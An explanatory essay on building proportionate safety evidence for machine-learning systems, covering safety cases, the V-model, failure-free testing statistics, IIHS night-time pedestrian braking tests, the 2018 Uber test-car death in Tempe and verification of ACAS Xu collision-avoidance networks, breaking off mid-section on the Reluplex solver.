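# Building proportionate safety evidence for AI-enabled systems from systems engineering, safety cases, testing and human-factors analysis

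## Four sources of evidence, and what machine learning changes

Safety assurance is the work of building justified confidence that a system has the safety properties its makers claim. The term also refers to the resulting confidence. Engineers practise safety assurance wherever a failure can injure or kill, such as on railways, aircraft, nuclear reactors and medical devices. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (National Academies, 2025) describes how developers have begun to build machine-learning components into such systems. These components get their behaviour from training on data instead of following explicit rules that somebody wrote, as conventional components do.

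Evidence about the safety of AI-enabled systems comes mainly from systems engineering, safety cases, verification and validation, and human-factors analysis, four disciplines that are older than the current kind of AI. Gathering evidence takes time and money, so engineers try to keep it proportionate, meaning that its amount and rigour match the harm a failure could cause and how much the component would contribute to that harm. Learned components make this harder because their behaviour can change with the data they receive, and a result from one set of conditions may not hold in another.

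One example is an automatic emergency brake for pedestrians. A camera, often paired with radar, scans the road ahead. Software, which now usually includes a learned detector, identifies people and estimates whether the car will hit one. If it predicts a collision and the driver does not act, the system brakes. These systems cut the rate of pedestrian crashes by 27% overall, according to *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), a release from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). The effect is negligible on dark roads, and most fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night.

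The brake can also cause harm by stopping the vehicle for nothing, so that the one behind runs into it. In *NHTSA*, a report by the trucking magazine Land Line on the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, truckers describe braking triggered by overpass shadows or guardrails on a curve. The regulator has been investigating 18 complaints about Freightliner trucks, some of which came to a complete stop in a travel lane. Complaints show that false braking happens, but not how often. They still matter to the design, because a detector that triggers on weaker signs of a person will miss fewer people but stop for more shadows.

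### What each discipline contributes

Systems engineering means deriving requirements, architecture and interfaces for a whole system, including its people and surroundings, and tracing those requirements to its parts. For the brake, systems engineers decide what it must do and how to divide the work among its parts. They define its operational design domain, the conditions (place, weather, users, traffic) in which they intend it to work. They also analyse hazards, for instance with fault trees, diagrams that trace an accident back to the combinations of failures that could produce it. This work produces documents, which do not show whether the production car behaves as they prescribe.

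Verification and validation fill part of that gap. Verification is checking that a component or system meets its stated requirements, and validation is checking that the requirements and the finished system suit the real use. A track test in which a car stops for a dummy at 25 mph verifies a requirement to stop for dummies at that speed. The dummies in IIHS's standard test wear black shirts and blue trousers, and validation includes checking whether they fairly represent people on a wet street in November. Testers produce reports, analyses and occasionally mathematical proofs. Passing many track tests does not establish how far the results apply beyond the conditions on the track.

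Human-factors analysis studies how people perceive, rely on, supervise and correct a system in real working conditions. A driver may not notice the warning chime, or may stamp on the accelerator when the car brakes unexpectedly. A driver who trusts the automatic brake may look at the road less, and one who has had several false stops may switch it off. Simulator studies and observation of drivers in ordinary traffic provide evidence about these behaviors. They cannot replace tests of the detector, since a study of forty drivers reveals little about how often the camera misses a child.

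A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. It adds no measurements of its own, but connects the results of systems engineering, testing and human-factors analysis to a conclusion that a regulator or a company's own safety board can accept or dispute.

### A small safety case

A much reduced case for the brake might look like this. The figures are invented.

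| Element | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim G1 | The pedestrian brake is acceptably safe in the stated conditions |
| Context C1 | City streets, day and night, wet or dry, up to 45 mph, with a licensed driver at the wheel |
| Strategy S1 | Argue over each hazard to which the brake can contribute |
| Assumption A1 | The hazard analysis has found all credible hazards |
| Sub-claim G2 | The brake misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 pedestrians in its path |
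| Assumption A2, attached to G2 | The test pedestrians represent the people the car will meet |
| Evidence for G2 | Track tests with dummies; detector results on recorded street scenes |
| Sub-claim G3 | The brake seldom stops the car without cause |
| Evidence for G3 | Logs of long drives in which engineers recorded the brake's commands without carrying them out |
| Sub-claim G4 | Drivers keep watching the road and can override the brake |
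| Evidence for G4 | A simulator study; observation of drivers over several months |

Engineers often draw such arguments in the goal structuring notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), published by the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), sets out the current rules. Rectangles hold claims, which are called "goals". Parallelograms hold strategies, the reasoning that links a claim to its sub-claims, and circles hold references to evidence. Context has its own symbol, while assumptions and justifications go in ovals marked A or J. Solid-headed arrows run from a claim to whatever supports it, and hollow-headed arrows run from a claim to its context. No chain of arrows may loop back, so a claim cannot support itself.

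In this notation, an assumption is a statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported, and it applies to the whole branch of argument beneath it. If A2 is false, G2 loses its support no matter how many tests the brake has passed. A defeater is safety engineers' term for a specific reason why a claim might be false or its evidence inadequate. For example, "the detector fails on people in reflective workwear" would be a defeater for G2.

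SCSC cautions that putting an argument into GSN does not make it true. The notation is meant to expose the reasoning so that readers can challenge it. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the British review of a fatal 2006 crash of a Nimrod military aircraft, found that a safety case can instead become a search for supporting material when its top claim already declares the aircraft acceptably safe.

### Down and up the V

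Conventional development follows the V-model. Engineers work down the left side of the V, from the needs of the whole system to the details of its parts. They build the parts at the bottom, then work up the right side, testing each level against the requirements set at the same level on the left.

For the brake, the top of the V could be the American standard FMVSS 127, which, according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, requires cars to detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness and to brake automatically for them at speeds up to 45 mph. One level down, engineers turn the speed into a distance. A car at 45 mph covers about 20 metres a second. If sensors, software and hydraulics need half a second to respond, and the tyres then slow the car by 8 metres per second every second, the car travels 10 metres before it starts to slow and another 25 (the square of the speed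 divided by twice the deceleration) before it stops. The detector must therefore report a pedestrian at 35 metres or more. On a wet road, where the tyres might manage only 5 metres per second every second, the distance is about 50 metres. The engineers then divide the half second among camera, detector and brake controller, and at the bottom programmers write code to meet each detailed requirement.

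On the way up, testers check individual pieces of code against the detailed requirements, then the combined parts against the architecture, then the car on a track against the 45 mph requirement. Validation comes at the top, with ordinary drivers on ordinary streets. Traceability links the two sides by connecting every requirement to a test and every piece of code to a requirement.

### The 4+1 principles

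Software standards differ a good deal between industries, but Hawkins, Habli and Kelly argue in *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance* that the standards share four principles, plus one that cuts across them. They illustrate each principle with an accident or a real system.

Principle 1 is that software safety requirements must address the software's contribution to system hazards. Some infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a patient's bloodstream, read one keystroke as several, so an entry of 10 mL an hour could become 100. A general requirement that the software be correct does not identify this failure. A useful safety requirement has to be specific enough for a tester to try to make the software violate it.

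Principle 2 is that engineers must preserve the intent of the requirements as they break them down into more detailed ones. In September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed in heavy rain at Warsaw. An A320's spoilers and thrust reversers slow it after landing, and the high-level requirement that they must not deploy in the air was sound. The detailed requirements defined "on the ground" as enough weight on both main landing gear or, for the spoilers only, wheels turning faster than 72 knots. The aircraft came down banked to one side, and the wheel that touched slid on a film of water. Neither condition held, so the spoilers and reversers stayed shut, as the specification prescribed, and two of the 70 people on board died. The 35-metre figure for the brake has the same weakness, since it preserves the intent of the 45 mph requirement only on a dry road.

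Principle 3 is that the software must satisfy its requirements. Hawkins and colleagues cite the 1999 loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander, whose descent engines probably shut down too early. Testers had not adequately checked how the flight software handled brief false signals from the touchdown sensors.

Principle 4 is that developers must identify and mitigate hazardous behaviour, including behaviour that no requirement covers. In 2005, the crew of a Boeing 777 out of Perth received spurious alerts, and the autopilot issued dangerous commands. One of the aircraft's accelerometers had failed four years earlier, and the software had correctly ignored it. But a restart erased the record of the fault, and when the backup accelerometer also failed, the software went back to using the broken one. The pilot disengaged the autopilot and returned safely.

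The remaining principle, 4+1, is that confidence in the other four must be proportionate to the software's contribution to system risk. This is the basis of proportionate evidence. No other system backs up the primary flight computer of a Boeing 777, so it needed the highest level of assurance, with triple redundancy and mathematical proofs. At the British nuclear power station Sizewell B, a hard-wired protection system backs up the computerised one. Their failure modes are sufficiently independent that the software contributes less to system risk, so its evidence can be lighter.

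In a hypothetical case, if the reactor protection as a whole may fail once in 10 million demands and the backup fails once in 1,000, the computer may fail as often as once in 10,000. This calculation multiplies the two failure rates, which is valid only if the failures are independent. A driver and an automatic brake also back each other up, but much less independently, since darkness hampers both and having the brake may change how the driver drives.

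Evidence differs in quality as well as quantity. Hawkins and colleagues propose that assessors consider whether a type of evidence suits the claim. A review, for example, is subjective, and a proof covers only the model it is about. They also propose considering whether each item is trustworthy, which depends on the people, methods and tools behind it and on how independent and closely reviewed the work was.

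A related rule in British safety practice requires those responsible to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). They must take each further precaution unless the money, time and trouble it takes would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Suppose a thermal camera adds $100 to the price of a car and prevents one death for every 100,000 cars, or $10 million per death prevented. To leave the camera out, the maker would have to show that this is grossly disproportionate. ALARP limits the risk that may remain, whereas proportionate evidence is about how sure the maker must be of that risk. The two are connected, because a maker with no credible estimate of the remaining risk will struggle to show that it is as low as reasonably practicable.

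Conventional standards express the proportion in grades, known as assurance or integrity levels:

- IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, has four levels, which depend on how much risk reduction a function must deliver. A function that acts only on demand may fail about once in 10 demands at the bottom of the lowest level and must fail less than once in 10,000 at the highest.
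- DO-178C, for aircraft software, grades by the severity of the consequences, from level A for catastrophic failures to level E for failures with no effect on safety.
- ISO 26262, for road vehicles, combines severity with how often the dangerous situation arises and with controllability, the chance that the driver or others can still avoid the harm. Its letters run the opposite way from the aviation ones, with D the strictest.

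### What breaks when behaviour is learned

The principles above suit software that one person writes and another can read. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2026) identify gaps that arise when a system learns its behaviour from data: specifications are incomplete, safety requirements do not trace to the metrics developers use to judge models, statistical tests do not scale, and remaining errors are hard to locate. Each gap affects one of these principles.

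Requirements need to cover every contribution to a hazard, but nobody can define in terms of pixels what a pedestrian looks like. If someone could, a programmer would code the rule instead of training a model. The training set, thousands of street scenes in which people have marked the pedestrians, takes the place of that definition, so anything missing from the scenes is also missing from the specification. Engineers can add wheelchair users or people carrying umbrellas once someone thinks of them, but they can never complete the list, and a reviewer cannot check a data set for omissions by reading it like a requirements document.

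Breaking down requirements becomes harder because the metrics developers use don't measure what the requirements specify. Developers typically score a detector frame by frame. Suppose a test includes 1,000 pedestrians, each visible in 20 video frames, and the detector finds the person in 99% of the 20,000 frames. If the 200 missed frames are scattered among the pedestrians, the brake works every time. If they belong to the same ten people, the car hits all ten. The score is 99% in both cases. It also doesn't distinguish missing a pedestrian at 80 metres, which leaves time for another look, from missing one at 30 metres, which is already too late at 45 mph. An engineer has to connect the 35-metre requirement to the frame score with an argument about distance, tracking over time and how misses cluster.

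Testers can check conventional code by picking a few inputs from each branch of the program, since the program treats all inputs in a branch by the same rule. A trained network's code is mostly a fixed sequence of multiplications and additions, nearly all of which run for any image, and its behaviour depends on millions of numerical weights, so testers have no such branches to sample. This also weakens the assurance levels. At the strictest levels in aviation, testers exercise every decision in the code, which is hard work for a flight computer but almost trivial for a network. The level still indicates how much confidence the risk requires, but doing more of the usual checks will not provide it. Aviation regulators have begun to write graded rules for learned components.

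Hazardous behaviour that no requirement mentions is the most awkward of the four. After the Perth incident, investigators could explain the fault in a sentence and engineers could correct the restart logic, but a detector that misses people in a certain posture has no faulty line of code to correct. Developers can add examples and retrain it, but retraining changes the weights that handle everything else, so it may cause errors in scenes the detector used to handle safely. The standards were weak in this area even before machine learning. Hawkins and colleagues found that they discuss the analysis of hazards within the software less than any other aspect.

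Machine learning also changes human-factors analysis. *Assurance of Safety-Critical AI-Enabled Capabilities* (2026) compares assurance practice for human organisations, conventional software and AI-enabled systems, and argues that some precepts developed for human organisations apply to AI more directly than they do by way of software assurance. The argument has some merit, because supervisors have always had to rely on colleagues whose reasoning they could not inspect. Practitioners at a workshop on the proposal saw critical gaps in data governance, explainability and teamwork between people and autonomous systems. Their views are experienced opinion and do not measure how often such gaps lead to accidents.

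### How far failure-free testing reaches

Without a specification to check line by line, much of the evidence has to be statistical. The simplest calculation is for a test with no failures.

Let p be the chance that the brake misses a pedestrian in one encounter. If encounters are independent, the chance of no miss in n of them is (1 − p)^n. To support the claim that the true rate is below p with 95% confidence, n must be so large that a brake with a rate of exactly p would get through unscathed only 5% of the time:

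(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

The logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, which gives n ≈ 3/p. For sub-claim G2, with p at 1 in 10,000, the test needs about 30,000 encounters without a miss. The 95% describes the procedure, which would pass a brake with a miss rate of p or worse at most one time in twenty. A plan that allows one miss needs about 4.7/p encounters, or 47,000.

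Thirty thousand encounters is a lot for a test track but feasible with recorded or simulated scenes, provided someone can show that the scenes resemble reality. For lower failure rates, the rule soon requires more testing than is practical. A rate of one in a million takes three million failure-free trials. One failure in a billion hours, the usual order of magnitude for catastrophic failures in airliners, takes three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years of continuous running. The arrangement at Sizewell B is attractive because an independent backup can relax the target for a single component to a level that testing can demonstrate.

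The rule also depends on conditions that are easy to break. The trials must be independent, but successive frames of one video are not, so 30,000 frames may amount to a few hundred encounters. The system must also stay the same, so in principle the count starts again after retraining. The trials must be representative, with each kind of encounter making up the same proportion of the test as it does in use.

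Distribution shift, a difference between the data on which developers trained or tested a model and the data it receives in use, violates the condition of representativeness. If f(c) is the failure rate in condition c and q(c) is the share of real encounters that occur in that condition, the failure rate in use is the sum of q(c) × f(c) over all conditions. A test estimates the same sum with its own shares in place of q(c). If a condition never appears in the test, the result gives no information about the failure rate in that condition, however large n is. For example, a detector that misses 1 in 100,000 people in ordinary clothes and everyone wearing reflective strips will probably pass a 30,000-trial test that contains no strips. On a road where 1 in 100 pedestrians wears them, it will miss about 1 in 100 pedestrians, a hundred times the limit in G2.

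IIHS ran an experiment close to this. Researchers drove three 2023 models at 25 mph towards an adult dummy that crossed their path at night, and varied its clothes and the lighting of the crosswalk, up to the federally recommended 20 lux. For two of the cars, this was the average reduction in speed with low beams:

| Car and crosswalk lighting | Black clothing | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White clothing |
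|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V, none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V, 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda CR-V, 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda CX-5, none | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda CX-5, 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda CX-5, 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

The Honda hit the dummy in 84% of all runs and the Mazda in 88%, while the third car, a Subaru Forester, hit it in only one. The Honda had earned "advanced", a good grade, in IIHS's own night-time rating, which used the dummy in its standard outfit. Strips on the limbs help human drivers recognise a moving person, but neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed at all when the dummy wore them.

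The Honda also did better with a dummy dressed in white at 10 lux than at 20. An engineer who had tested only in darkness and at 20 lux could not have predicted the result at 10, so a grid of passed tests gives less assurance than it would for a mechanical brake.

The collision percentages come from test runs that the researchers chose, so they do not estimate how often collisions happen on streets. IIHS tested whole cars from the outside and could not explain the failures, so the experiment does not show that a learned component caused them. The cause hardly matters for assumption A2 in the safety case, because tests of either car using the standard outfit would not support a claim about road workers.

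One remedy is to apply the 3/p rule to each condition separately. The four outfits and three levels of lighting make twelve combinations, which raises the number of encounters needed from 30,000 to 360,000, even without varying the rain, the speed or the pedestrian's height. Narrowing the operational design domain requires less testing, but a brake that its makers do not vouch for after dark is of limited use. Engineers can also add a runtime monitor, a separate check that blocks or replaces the component's unsafe outputs during use, but the monitor needs evidence of its own.

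The systems themselves also change, so old results can understate or overstate current performance. *Nighttime Vehicle Pedestrian Detection Improves, But Risks Remain for Roadside Workers* (2025), from the American motoring association AAA, reports that pedestrian braking systems avoided 60% of night-time collisions in its tests, up from none in 2019, but that high-visibility clothing could still interfere with detection. In November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline for FMVSS 127 from 2029 to 2031. Its *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* reports that 2025 models had difficulty consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light in preliminary tests. The agency has also asked for data on false activations and the risks of unexpected braking.

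## The Uber test-car death in Tempe, 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with an automated driving system it was still developing. Rafaela Vasquez, whom Uber employed to watch the road and take over in an emergency, sat alone behind the wheel.

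The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's logs and cabin video. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) found that the sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the car hit her at 39 mph.

### The last six seconds

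The car scanned its surroundings with radar, cameras and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software labelled each object it detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and a goal that came with the label. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was usually to continue along that lane. Objects labelled "other" had no goal, and the software treated them as stationary. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no goal either, but the software could predict their path from their speed while it kept labelling them as pedestrians.

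Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions and started again as if the object had just appeared.

| Seconds before impact | Speed | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Vehicle and other, alternating | Stationary, or along the left lane |
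| 2.6 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Herzberg was walking across the road. In *Death By Uber 1*, a human-factors critique of the investigations, Marc Green calculates that she covered about 35 feet in the 5.6 seconds, a brisk walking pace. A line through her successive positions would have led into the car's path. But the software, which never labelled her a pedestrian, discarded those positions each time it changed her label. When a label lasted long enough for the software to predict her path, it predicted that she would head up the road instead of across it.

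At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the pedestrian, but by 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible. Avoiding her now required braking harder than the limit Uber had set for the software, 7 metres per second squared. In such an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and the operator had a chance to take over, but it did not alert the operator when the delay began. If the car still could not avoid the collision after that second, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, but did not brake hard to reduce the force of the impact. In Tempe, the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber had introduced the delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document from the same investigation, describes the operator as the primary countermeasure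 in these situations.

Removing the delay alone would probably have changed little, though it looks like the worst of these choices. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact and travelling at 19 metres a second. Uber also limited how fast the braking could build up, so the software needed 1.4 seconds to reach maximum braking. By a rough calculation from the logged speeds, the car would still have hit Herzberg at over 30 mph without the delay. The software predicted the collision so late that even full braking from the first instant would have stopped the car only just short of her, in about 21 metres, assuming it slowed at the rate police measured on that road, 9 metres per second every second.

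Vasquez looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up one second before it. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car struck. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start to respond, and would probably have avoided the collision or reduced its force.

### What the factory brake would have done

The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency brake, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Uber had set both to switch off whenever its own system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and the Volvo's brake module had no rule for choosing between commands from two sources.

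Volvo later simulated the crash with its own systems switched on, in 20 runs that varied Herzberg's speed and angle. The warning came 2.5 seconds before impact and the brake engaged 1.4 seconds before it. With no response from the driver, the car avoided her in 17 runs because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

These numbers come from the manufacturer, and the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. Volvo's specified limits also call for some caution, because the brake was rated for pedestrians only up to 43 mph, slightly below the car's speed, and could cut that speed by at most 28 mph. The simulation gets some support from physical tests by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation. It sent the same model towards a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably.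 The evidence is enough to show that Uber gave up a useful protection, but not that Herzberg would have had a 17 in 20 chance of escaping.

Uber also simulated the crash with its September 2018 software, which recognised the pedestrian 88 metres away and braked in time. The result is weaker evidence of how the software would handle other pedestrians, because Uber had changed it after studying this crash.

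### Requirements, road tests and supervision

The missing provision for people crossing between crosswalks was a systems-engineering failure. Uber knew about the hazard and trained operators to expect jaywalkers, and operators told the NTSB that they met them routinely. But nobody turned this knowledge into a software requirement, a step that the first of Hawkins and colleagues' principles calls for. The rule that discarded earlier positions was a conventional design error. A learned classifier may well change the label it gives a dark figure with a bicycle, and a sound architecture would have kept tracking the figure regardless. Uber adopted that design after the crash.

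Validation should have revealed the problem before a pedestrian was killed. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. By the 3/p rule, 50,000 trips without a death would support a claim of fewer than one death in about 17,000 trips, provided that the trips were comparable and the software stayed the same. They would be much weaker evidence of how the software handled someone crossing in the dark, partly because an operator who brakes for a jaywalker prevents the crash that would have revealed the software's failure. Uber's records listed 37 earlier crashes and incidents during autonomous driving. Another vehicle hit the test car in 33 of them, and none involved the test car hitting a pedestrian.

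A track test with a dummy walking a bicycle across the road would have addressed the question directly. Uber did use moving dummies on a closed course to train its operators. Counting how often operators take over cannot replace such tests. NTSB notes the criticism that a developer can improve this figure by letting the software get closer to danger before operators take over.

The human-factors failure began with staffing. Uber originally put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. In September and October 2017 it gave both jobs to one person, who could record events on a simpler tablet. This let Uber run more cars, but it also removed a colleague who might have seen the hazard or noticed that the driver had stopped looking.

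Automation complacency is the decline in people's monitoring of an automated system, typically because it seldom fails. Before the Tempe crash, researchers had found it in air traffic control, aviation and simulated industrial plants, and the NTSB had identified overreliance on automation in a fatal car crash in Florida. People detect failures less well when failures are rare, so the human backup can get worse as the automation gets better. Evidence that people supervised an early, error-prone version well therefore doesn't show that they will supervise a later version well. For similar reasons, a safety case for driverless taxis needs separate evidence about the remote staff who assist them.

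Vasquez had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. On her last trip she looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving, including once for 26.5 seconds on the stretch of road where the crash later happened. Uber had cameras pointing at its operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings.

### An assumption with no evidence

Uber had a reason for each decision that removed a layer of protection. The table shows what each decision left to the operator.

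| Decision | Uber's reason | What it left to the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off the Volvo's warning and brake | Radar interference and conflicting commands | Braking for anyone Uber's software misjudged |
| Delay emergency braking and omit hard braking when a crash was unavoidable | False alarms | Recognising the emergency without an alert |
| Replace two operators with one | A simpler tablet, and more cars on the road | Watching the road and recording events, with nobody to notice a lapse |

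An engineer looking at any one row could regard the operator as a reasonable backup. The danger came from the combination, and Uber had no argument that considered the rows together. The NTSB found that the group had no formal safety plan and no safety division. Its head of operations also served as safety manager, without experience in safety management.

The claim that an operator would intervene in time was therefore an assumption, and Uber already had evidence against it. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones through infrequent video checks, most of which followed a report of a possible violation. It retrained nine of them and dismissed the other nine. As far as the NTSB could find, Uber had never checked Vasquez's recordings.

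If emergencies had arisen at random moments that night, the operator would have been looking down for about one in three of them. She would have had time to recover in some of those cases, and one trip by one operator does not represent the whole fleet. But an electronic safety function that failed one time in three would not meet even the lowest safety integrity level in IEC 61508.

### Uber's framework and UL 4600

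Uber stopped road tests after the crash, and Arizona suspended the company's permission to test. When Uber resumed testing in Pittsburgh in December 2018, it kept its cars to a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph. Each car again had two operators, and a camera system sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds. Uber had changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's built-in automatic emergency braking could stay active, and Uber's own software no longer delayed emergency braking.

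In July 2019 Uber announced a safety case framework that it hoped other developers would adopt. Quartz, a business news site, reported it as the industry's first safety case. In *Uber Advanced Technologies Group publishes its "Safety Case Framework"*, a post on a specialist mailing list, Thomas (2019) objected that Uber had published goals without addressing how safe is safe enough or what evidence would demonstrate it. He wanted to see at least one hard goal, such as cybersecurity, worked out in detail. The objection was fair because a set of goals is only the upper part of a safety case.

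The American standards body UL followed with a more general standard, UL 4600, which covers safety cases for autonomous products. The first edition, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), requires a safety case built on explicit claims and provides long lists of prompts, which are topics that the safety case's writers must consider. The third and current edition, announced in March 2023 in UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023), adds self-driving trucks.

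UL 4600 would not have suited the car in Tempe well. The scope in UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) assumes that the vehicle operates without human supervision, but Uber's test depended on a human operator. NTSB also expected that the standard would not give comprehensive guidance on road testing. A test programme needs its own safety case, whose main claim covers the car and its operator together. Some developers have moved in this direction. For example, Autonomous Vehicle International quotes Aurora, a maker of self-driving systems, as saying that its framework can also cover vehicles with an operator at the wheel.

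### Would a safety case have exposed the gap?

There is a good argument that it would. Drawing the case as a diagram would have shown that all three decisions in the table depended on the same claim, that the operator notices hazards and acts in time. In a reply to Thomas on the mailing list, M. A. Jackson argued that designers must state their assumptions about the operating environment and assess the risk that those assumptions are wrong. Applying this to the operator would have led designers to the phone violations and the research on complacency.

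Outside reviewers might have pressed the point. Pennsylvania introduced a voluntary review of test plans after the crash, and all six companies that applied had to supply more documents or clarification before they got a permit. This suggests that reviewers find gaps in the documentation, but it doesn't show that their questions made the tests safer.

The opposing view is that the same people would have written the same belief into a safety case. A case from early 2018 could have cited at least three weeks of training, a written test, a driving test, drills with jaywalking dummies, a phone ban enforced by dismissal and a camera in every car, all of which existed. Vasquez had passed the training and received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. Goal structuring notation would have let the author mark the operator's attention as an assumption and leave it unsupported. Critics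 who say that safety cases invite confirmation bias have this kind of document in mind.

The first view is more convincing about the dependence on one person, because that dependence is hard to overlook once it is written on a single page. Whether the safety case would have exposed the assumption as false depends on what evidence its reviewers accepted. Training records would not have been enough, because they show what operators can do, and the claim was about what they actually do on their seventieth lap.

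Better evidence would have taken about a day of someone's time, well within what was proportionate given how much depended on the operator. Suppose the safety case had included the claim that operators look away for three seconds or more in fewer than 1 in 100 minutes of driving. By the 3/p rule, a reviewer would need 300 minutes of video from the cameras Uber had already installed, picked at random across operators and shifts, with no such lapse. Vasquez had seven lapses of that length in the last three minutes before the crash.

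### Responsibility in court

NTSB, which does not assign legal blame, named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency, Arizona's insufficient oversight, and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. Green objects that this ranking contradicts NTSB's own lengthy explanation of why people in Vasquez's position stop paying attention. The objection is useful for prevention, since replacing one operator with another would have left the same weakness in place.

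Only the operator, Vasquez, was prosecuted. In March 2019 an Arizona county attorney found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable (Polk, 2019), having reviewed the case because the local prosecutor had previously worked with the company. Uber had settled with Herzberg's family (Fortune, 2019). Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide and pleaded guilty in July 2023 to the lesser charge of endangerment. Transport Topics' *Backup Driver in Autonomous Uber Death Pleads Guilty* reports a sentence of three years' supervised probation.

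The two sides disputed what Vasquez was looking at. The NTSB concluded that her personal phone had distracted her, and records show it was streaming a television show throughout the trip. Her lawyers said the show was playing on the passenger seat while she read a work messaging program on another phone. They also argued that Uber should share the blame for sending her out without a second employee. The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. But since autumn 2017, Uber had also required its lone operators to record events on the tablet.

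## Neural networks for aircraft collision avoidance: what proof covers

If a neural network is small enough, engineers can prove a claim about every input in a range instead of checking only a sample. The best-studied example is a set of networks that researchers built for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system that issues turn advisories to uncrewed aircraft.

### A table too large for the aircraft

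ACAS Xu belongs to a family of systems meant to replace the collision-avoidance equipment that large airliners carry today. Engineers flight-tested it in 2014. Its designers modelled an encounter between two aircraft as a series of decisions under uncertainty, rather than writing rules for turning. They then used an optimisation method called dynamic programming to score every possible advisory in every situation, which produced a very large table.

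Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe the seven quantities that define a situation:

- the distance to the other aircraft, called the intruder (ρ)
- the direction of the intruder, measured from the aircraft's own heading (θ)
- the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own (ψ)
- the aircraft's own speed (v_own)
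- the intruder's speed (v_int)
- the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation (τ)
- the previous advisory

The five advisories are "clear of conflict", which means that no turn is needed, and weak (1.5 degrees a second) or strong (3 degrees a second) turns to the left or right. The table holds five scores for each of 120 million situations, or 600 million numbers. It takes up more than 2 gigabytes, even after the designers thinned it by a factor of 180. Older avionics computers have room for perhaps 120 megabytes, and certifying new hardware is slow and expensive.

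The researchers therefore trained a neural network to reproduce the scores. Their first network needed only 2.4 megabytes, and its advisory differed from the table's in about 2% of situations, but it took 50 times as long to run. To recover the speed, they divided the job among 45 small networks, one for each combination of the five previous advisories and nine values of τ. Only one runs at a time, taking the other five quantities as inputs and returning five scores. In the version that other researchers later studied, the lowest score marks the best advisory, and each network has six hidden layers of 50 units and about 13,000 weights.

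In 10 million simulated encounters, the final networks had 1.45 near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters and the table had 1.47, a difference too small to call an improvement. An earlier set of 45 networks had a worse rate of 1.85 before the team changed the training. Such averages are useful, but they do not rule out a dangerous advisory in a situation the simulation never sampled. The networks have remained a research project. Perotto (2024), in *Using Deep RL to Improve the ACAS-Xu Policy*, still describes the system's specification as a huge table.

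### How a solver covers every input

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a program that can prove statements about these networks. The program exploits the simple form of their hidden units, which are called rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the values from the previous layer. If the sum is positive, the unit is active and outputs the sum unchanged, and if it is negative, the unit is inactive and outputs zero.

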